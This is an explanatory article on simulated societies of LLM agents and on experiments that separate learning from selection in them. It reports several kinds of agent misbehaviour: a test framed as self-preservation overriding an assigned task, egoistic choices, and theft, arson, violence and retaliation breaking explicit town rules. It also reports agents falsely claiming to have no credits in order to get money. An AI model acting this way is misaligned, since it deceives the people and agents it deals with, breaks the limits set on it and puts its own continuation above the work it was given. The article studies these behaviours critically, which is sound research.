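In a separate test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o complied in every trial when the path was safe but in only 33.3 percent when it crossed a deadly poison zone. They see this as self-preservation overriding the task. It could also be that the agents judged the task impossible, since an agent that dies on the way can't collect the treasure. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every trial despite the poison.

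Newer models have replaced all eight, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the experiment is still a useful warning that one sentence may change how selfish a model appears.

### Giving different models the same prompt

*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) reports a larger comparison of models. In each simulation, 225 agents on the same model choose among nine neighbourhoods with room for 50 residents each. When a fraction ρ of a neighbourhood's places is taken, each resident's reward is 2ρ if ρ is at most 0.5, and 1.5 − ρ otherwise. The best outcome for the group is 25 residents in every neighbourhood.

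An agent can gain by making this outcome harder to reach. Suppose one neighbourhood has 20 residents who each get a reward of 0.8, and another has 30 who each get 0.9. An agent that moves from the first to the second raises its own reward from 0.8 to 0.88 but lowers the total reward by 1.28. The prompt describes both the personal and the collective reward and leaves the agent to decide between them.

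Li and colleagues call an action egoistic if it lowers the total without harming the agent, and altruistic if it raises the total without benefiting the agent. The remaining actions help both the total and the agent, harm both, or have some other combination of effects.

| Model | Egoistic actions | Altruistic actions |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |
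| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 6.2% | 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.2% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 53.8% |

Because the prompt was the same, the differences suggest an effect of training. Two published logs show the contrast at the first step, before either agent had a history. An o1-mini agent moved to raise its reward from 0.96 to 0.98, although it had calculated that the total would fall by 1.44. A DeepSeek-R1 agent accepted a drop in its own reward from 0.98 to 0.96 to raise the total by 1.40. These examples were chosen to illustrate the difference, so they cannot show how common such first moves were.

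Li and colleagues describe the tendencies as intrinsic to the models and stable across prompts. That description fits Gemini 2.5 Pro best, which took no egoistic actions with any of the three prompts. But a prompt that told agents to plan ahead and consider how their choices affect other people's decisions reduced egoistic actions from 14.5 to 0 percent for o1-mini and from 54.5 to 26.3 percent for o3-mini. For these two models, selfishness depended on instructions as well as training. Some of the percentages may also rest on very few decisions. Gemini's figures, for example, would fit only 13 moves in total.

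Li and colleagues also let agents post messages and "like" each other's posts, so agents could influence one another within a run. With the standard prompt, this raised o1-mini's altruistic actions from 0.3 to 2.7 percent. With the planning prompt, it raised altruistic actions from 0 to 16.2 percent and egoistic ones from 0 to 24.4 percent, so communication did not simply make the agents less selfish.

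### Five worlds with the same rules

The most widely reported comparison of models comes from a company, Emergence AI. Its paper *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, May 2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. The agents in every town had the same roles, tools and rules, including a ban on theft, violence and arson. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. The crime counts below cover successful punches, thefts and acts of arson, and come from the company's post about the project, also titled *Emergence World*.

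| Model | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead within about four days) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixture | 352 | 3 |

The company ran each world "several times" without saying how many, and these figures describe one run of each. It says the exact numbers varied but the general pattern did not. Angelo's *Fortune* article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026), presented the results as a ranking, which the paper explicitly declines to do. The counts also need care, because the paper's breakdown of crimes in the mixed world adds up to 237, not 352.

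No world gained new agents, so inheritance played no part. The deaths are also not a reliable sign of selfishness. The GPT-5-mini agents died because they failed to take the actions they needed to survive, while all the Gemini agents survived in the world with the highest crime count.

In the Grok world, the first punches came within hours, and five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day. The headline of Desmarais's Euronews report, *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, suggests a more gradual decline. Long experience cannot explain behaviour that started so early, although a few hours of arguments might have contributed.

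The Gemini world changed more over time. An automated classifier flagged about 15 violations a day in the first two days and about 73 a day in the last week. These flags are less reliable than the crime counts because they include failed attempts and mentions of earlier violations, which would build up in the agents' notes. Still, a fivefold rise is a good reason to look for an effect of experience or changing conditions.

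Instructions probably also mattered. Every agent had a need called Influence, and the prompt said that agents could satisfy it by asserting "social dominance through physical interactions", but also that physical violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The intelligence specialist's role included the advice "Take what you can". In the published log of the Grok world, the first punches were between these two agents.

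Claude agents with the same roles committed no crimes, so these instructions alone were not enough to cause crime. They may still have been necessary, and running the Grok world without them would test this. The prompt also told each agent which model it was running on. An agent told that it is Grok might act as it expects Grok to act, so a strict comparison of models would remove that line.

Crime counts leave out some selfish behaviour. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims against the record of credits, the town's currency. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world in which an agent asked for credits while falsely claiming to have none, compared with 4 in the Grok world. A lie told to five agents counts as five cases. The Grok world lasted only about four days, so the daily rates were similar, and by this measure the agents in the Claude world were no less selfish than those in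 the Grok world.

The mixed world shows how the same model behaves among different neighbours. Violations made up 4.6 percent of Grok agents' actions in their own world but 0.4 percent in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more peaceful majority restrained them. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the Grok world had all ten roles and the mixed world had only three Grok agents, none of them the conflict mediator. A better comparison would use the same three roles in both worlds over the same number of days.

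The clearest case of experience affecting behaviour in the run involves Kade, an agent running on Claude. Kade broke no rules in the Claude world. In the mixed world, it broke none until day 10, after Flora, an agent running on Gemini, had burned down its home and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora, mentioning the fires, and stole from it twice. These were its only violations in 4,122 actions.

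Emergence AI suggests that agents like Kade can learn unsafe norms from those around them. Kade's behaviour looks more like retaliation, since it acted only against the agent that had harmed it. If it had adopted a general norm of stealing, it would probably have stolen from others too. Researchers could restart the mixed world from day 9 several times, with and without further fires, to find out whether the fires caused the thefts.

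## Experiments that separate learning from selection

A researcher who can rerun a society can switch learning or selection off and see whether the behaviour still appears.

Suppose that learning and selection are both possible in a new fishing society. The agents keep notes from round to round. When an agent goes bankrupt, the program replaces it with a new one, whose prompt is a reworded copy of a high earner's. The average catch rises from 3 units in round 1 to 8 in round 30. The agents may have learned to take more, the program may have copied the prompts that encourage larger catches, or both. Four tests can help to distinguish these explanations, and it makes sense to start with the one that needs the fewest resources.

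### Wipe the memory and restart

The researcher deletes all notes and histories, refills the lake, keeps the current prompts and runs one more round. If the catch drops to 3, the notes or histories were keeping it high. If it stays at 8, the inherited prompts are the cause. A catch of 5 or 6 suggests that both contributed.

Only the first round or two after the wipe count as evidence, because the agents may soon learn the same thing again. A wipe can also miss lessons stored outside the memory file. The bidders that Ying and colleagues studied stored their lessons by rewriting their own instructions, so those lessons would survive the deletion of a memory file and look inherited.

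Memories from one task can affect behaviour in an unrelated one. *Shachi* (2025) moved agents from a simulated social network and a simulated economy into a test of cognitive biases without clearing their memories. The agents' biases shifted in ways that depended on which simulation they came from. Those from the social network, for instance, had a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

Wiping the agents' notes shows where a behaviour is stored, but it may not show how the behaviour arose. If the program also gave each newcomer a copy of a rich agent's notes, selection could act on the notes, and the wipe would delete the results of selection along with everything the agents had learned. A drop to 3 would then be consistent with either learning or selection.

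Chance affects every run, so one restart is not enough. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran the same world of 50 chatting agents ten times from identical starting conditions. Of 37 society-wide measurements, 32 were stable across the runs, but five were not, including how strongly agents preferred contacts from their own region.

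### Move late prompts or memories into a new society

The next test starts a new society with a full lake and gives some agents only the prompts from round 30 and others only the notes from that round. If the agents with the prompts take 8 units in their first round, those prompts are enough to produce the behaviour.

Alisch and colleagues took an agent whose persona prompt made it strongly authoritarian, gave twenty other agents either its persona prompt or its memory, and then tested their personalities. Each change moved the recipients about 60 percent of the way towards the authoritarian agent, and memory moved them slightly further than the prompt did. In another test, the researchers swapped the memories and conversations of two agents and restarted the world. From its next turn, each agent behaved like the one whose history it had received.

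The two effects add up to more than 100 percent, so they can't be separate shares of one total. One reason may be that the authoritarian agent wrote its own memory, which therefore reflects its persona as well as its experience. All twenty recipients received their text from the same donor, in one world and on one model, so the balance between persona and memory could differ elsewhere.

The form of the transplanted text matters too. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured what is lost when an agent passes on a short account of its experience instead of the experience itself. A chain of eight agents made only as much progress as a single agent made in about four lives. A transplanted summary might therefore have no effect even if the donor had learned a lot.

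A full history can cause the opposite error. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) points out that a full history contains the earlier model's patterns of reasoning and action as well as information about the task. A new fishing agent that reads thirty catches in a row might just continue the series. Trying both a full history and a summary would reveal such problems.

A successful transplant establishes that the text carries the behaviour, which selection on prompts requires. But it doesn't show whether an agent learned the rule "take 8" or the program selected it, because the rule works equally well either way.

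Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, checked for inheritance before he tested selection. His tiny language models reproduce by writing out a program that trains their offspring. In the simplest version, every copying error he observed was fatal, so no variant survived to produce offspring he could examine. He then added comments to the program, which the models copy but never run. In one surviving mutant, the word "ever" in a comment had become "evs.", and all 20 of its children had the same error, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

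### Replace agents at random

The researcher tests selection by running a neutral condition, in which the program chooses at random which agents to remove and which prompts to reword and copy. If the catch still rises to 8, selection is not needed to explain the rise, which could come from learning, luck or mutation bias.

The agents that drop out and the parents both have to be chosen at random. If bankrupt agents still dropped out and only the parents were random, success would affect which prompts survived.

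Mutation bias is a particular risk when a language model does the rewording, because the model might change "take 3" to "take as much as you need" even if greedy agents had no advantage.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied such biases by removing selection. They had language models modify small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change. In 87 percent of these chains, more than 93 percent of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A standard method that replaces random parts of a program showed no comparable convergence. In a population, a similar bias could make unrelated prompts more alike, and an observer might mistake this for the spread of a successful prompt.

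A bias can also look like inheritance, because a model that rewrites an agent's prompt may move it towards a rival's behaviour by accident. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, combined the prompts of negotiating agents with examples of a more successful rival's replies. They requested a "dose" of the rival's behaviour, such as 30 percent, and compared the result with a zero-dose version. When the model was free to rewrite the whole prompt, the requested dose produced only about a third of the intended movement beyond the zero-dose version. Adding short rules based on the rival's replies to an unchanged prompt worked much better.

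To avoid mistaking attrition for learning, Chong and colleagues also counted a run as successful only if its final average beat the best of the original prompts, which attrition alone cannot achieve. Every run with added rules met this criterion, but no run with free rewriting did.

Luck matters most in small populations. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026), GPT-4o agents named an object and saw the names that others used. They came to agree on one name without any reward. With 8 agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run, but with 800 agents, a weak bias made "Cat" win consistently. So if one prompt takes over a society of 20 agents in a single run, that is little evidence that the prompt was better. Tanaka argues that researchers need this kind of neutral baseline to detect selection.

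The neutral condition should also have about as many replacements as the society it is compared with. Each replacement involves another rewording, so mutation bias can have more effect in a run with more replacements. Agents that can see who leaves may also notice that success no longer affects who is replaced, and change their behaviour.

### Hide the payment rule and all feedback

Agents that are given the rules can plan ahead without any selection, as they could in the donor game by Vallinder and Hughes. To prevent this, the researcher removes the payment rule, the balances, the results of earlier rounds and any mention of replacement from the agents' prompts. The model that rewords the prompts must not receive this information either, because it could then deliberately improve the prompts.

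If the catch still rises, the agents cannot be learning from their results or planning around a rule they have read. Selection and mutation bias remain possible explanations, and the neutral condition can separate them. If the catch no longer rises, the agents needed some of the missing information. They may have used it to learn or to plan, and the researcher can find out which by restoring one piece at a time.

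Agents may guess what a study is about even when the prompt doesn't tell them. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports a test in which six recent models read the instructions from 576 simulation studies and tried to infer what each study was about. They succeeded in 65.2 percent of cases, and in about 91 percent for studies of public goods and shared resources. A model that recognizes an experiment about overfishing might act on what it has read about such experiments. Asking the model in a separate call what it thinks the study is about would show how serious this risk is.

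Hiding the rule may also change nothing because the agents were already ignoring it. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), groups of six agents contributed to a fund that had to reach a target. If it fell short, they lost all their savings with a probability that varied between games. Four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, although this could only cost them money. Such agents might behave the same with or without the rule, which would not be evidence of selection.

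### Cross learning with selection

A researcher can combine the tests by running four societies, one for each combination of learning on or off and selection on or off. The researcher switches learning off by clearing the agents' memory after each round and hiding all results, and switches selection off by having the program replace agents at random. The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the average catch in round 30 of a society whose average started at 3.

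| Invented example | Selection off | Selection on |
|---|---|---|
| Learning off | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Learning on | 5.0 | 8.0 |

With learning and selection both off, the catch rises by 0.5 units to 3.5, which could be mutation bias. Relative to that society, learning alone adds 1.5 units and selection alone adds 1.0. If the two effects were independent, a society with both would reach 3.5 + 1.5 + 1.0 = 6.0. It reaches 8.0, and the extra 2.0 units are the interaction between learning and selection.

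An interaction like this could arise if selection spread prompts that help agents learn. For example, the prompt "study what the richest agent does" helps only agents that can see the others' results, so it would spread only in the society with learning.

In this example, how much of the rise is due to selection depends on whether learning is on. Selection adds 1.0 unit when learning is off and 3.0 when it is on, which is 22 or 67 percent of the 4.5-unit difference between the society with both processes and the one with neither. The Price equation cannot resolve this, because it describes only what happened in one society. Reporting all four averages is clearer.

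An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it depends on four averages instead of two. If results vary equally in all four societies, measuring the interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes twice as many runs of each society.

Leaving out some combinations of conditions saves money but makes the results ambiguous. *Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (2026) examined an evolutionary system with three components that could each be on or off, and tested five of the eight possible combinations. As the paper acknowledges, the effects of single components are therefore partly mixed up with their interactions.

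### A market of agents that cannot learn

The market study that Pilgrim and colleagues published in October 2026 has the clearest example of a neutral condition. Its 20 agents had no memory or feedback, and new agents inherited only a system prompt. In each run, the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to solve problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936) for 25 rounds. Neither the agents nor the model that reworded the prompts had access to the market's payment rules.

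Pilgrim and colleagues ran each of three conditions ten times, with the same ten sets of problems:

- **Fines for errors.** Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, but a wrong answer cost 500. An agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even.
- **Charge for tokens.** The starting balance and the payment were the same. Errors cost nothing, but each output token cost 1 unit, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer.
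- **Neutral.** There was no money. In each round, the program replaced two random agents with reworded copies of random members of the population.

In the two markets, newcomers replaced bankrupt agents and inherited from the most profitable survivors. The last two columns of the table describe lineages, each made up of one of the 20 original agents and its descendants.

| Condition | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per answer, first → last round | Lineages left at the end | Share of the largest lineage |
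|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

In the market with fines, accuracy rose by 57 points when success affected copying. It also rose, to 67 percent, in the neutral condition, where success had no effect on copying. The final gap between the two conditions was 27 points, less than half of the rise. Without the neutral condition, the whole rise would have looked like the effect of selection.

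In the market that charged for tokens, the effect of selection looks larger when accuracy is compared with the neutral condition instead of its starting level. Accuracy ended 27 points below its starting level and 57 points below the neutral condition. If rewording tends to make prompts more careful, selection also counteracted that tendency.

The rise in the neutral condition was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for making twelve tests. The correction raised the p-value, the probability of a change at least this large by chance alone, from 0.039 to 0.117. Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out mutation bias, and with only ten runs, the lack of significance is weak evidence against it.

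All four changes in the two markets were significant from the first round to the last, but only three of the final values also differed significantly from the neutral condition. The fourth change was the rise in tokens in the market with fines, where the final average of 443 was not clearly different from the neutral condition's 383. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute the other three changes to selection.

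The gap of 27 points may be an underestimate. The market with fines replaced only 0.74 agents per round on average, compared with 2 in the neutral condition, so its prompts went through fewer rewordings. If mutation bias grew in proportion to the number of replacements, it would account for about 11 of the 57 points. The market that charged for tokens replaced 1.99 agents per round, so comparing it with the neutral condition is fairer.

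The lineages also show why a neutral condition is useful. By the end of a typical neutral run, about 13 of the 20 original lineages had disappeared by chance, so the loss of lineages is not in itself a sign of selection. The token market had about the same number of replacements but lost many more lineages. In eight of its ten runs, and in none of the neutral runs, all the final agents descended from one original agent.

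### Why charging for tokens reduced accuracy

The token market did not penalize wrong answers, and its agents became much less accurate. Accuracy fell because accuracy and token use are correlated traits, meaning they change together through a shared mechanism. The model solves these problems better when it writes out its working, which uses tokens. Prompts that suppress the working therefore save money but produce more errors.

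Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. It was 0.78 among agents in the neutral condition, so the link comes from the model rather than from selection.

The evolved prompts illustrate the mechanism. Prompts from the last rounds of the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", and one from the market with fines included "Double-check your calculations". The rewording produced many variants without anyone designing these instructions for the markets, and the variants that kept their agents solvent had more chances to be copied.

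Pilgrim and colleagues compare these cheap, mostly wrong agents to the selfish AI systems that Hendrycks predicted. The agents resemble those systems only in the effect of their behaviour, because they never saw a price or a balance and so could not have been trying to save money.

Traits can be correlated, so selection may change a trait even if the designer wrote no rule about it. Charging for tokens and fining errors in the same market might prevent the collapse in accuracy. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest this as a follow-up.

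The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and other models might reword prompts with a different bias. The researchers also built the copying into the program and used a pilot to adjust the rewording instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. The results therefore show that selection can shape agents under these rules, but not how often it does so in real markets. The experiment also cannot show how learning and selection interact, because learning was off in every condition. Testing this would require giving the agents a record of their results, both in a market and in a version with random replacement.

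### How common these controls are

Full neutral conditions still appear to be rare. The studies of the donor game and the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, did not include a neutral condition. No one seems to have published a count. *The PIMMUR Principles* audits 576 studies from 350 papers for six features, such as whether agents have memory and whether the prompt dictates the outcome, but it does not check for a neutral condition.

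The 2026 studies by Gurkan and colleagues, Tanaka, and Chong and colleagues each use part of the design, but unlike the study by Pilgrim and colleagues, none of them compared a complete market or society with a version that replaced agents at random.

Controls that limit learning are easier to find. For example, Hansen and colleagues removed the agents' memory in the Energy Society. Willis and colleagues had their models write all strategies in advance, so selection could act without learning. Huynh and colleagues measured how much each model earned in different groups and calculated which of them selection would favour. In a population of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high.

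A study with copying doesn't need a separate neutral run if a program copies traits exactly or changes them at random with known probabilities, because researchers can then calculate what would happen without selection. In the simulation by Willis and colleagues, for example, mutation was equally likely to produce either attitude, so chance alone would give each attitude half the users on average. When a language model rewrites the traits, researchers don't know its bias in advance and have to measure it.
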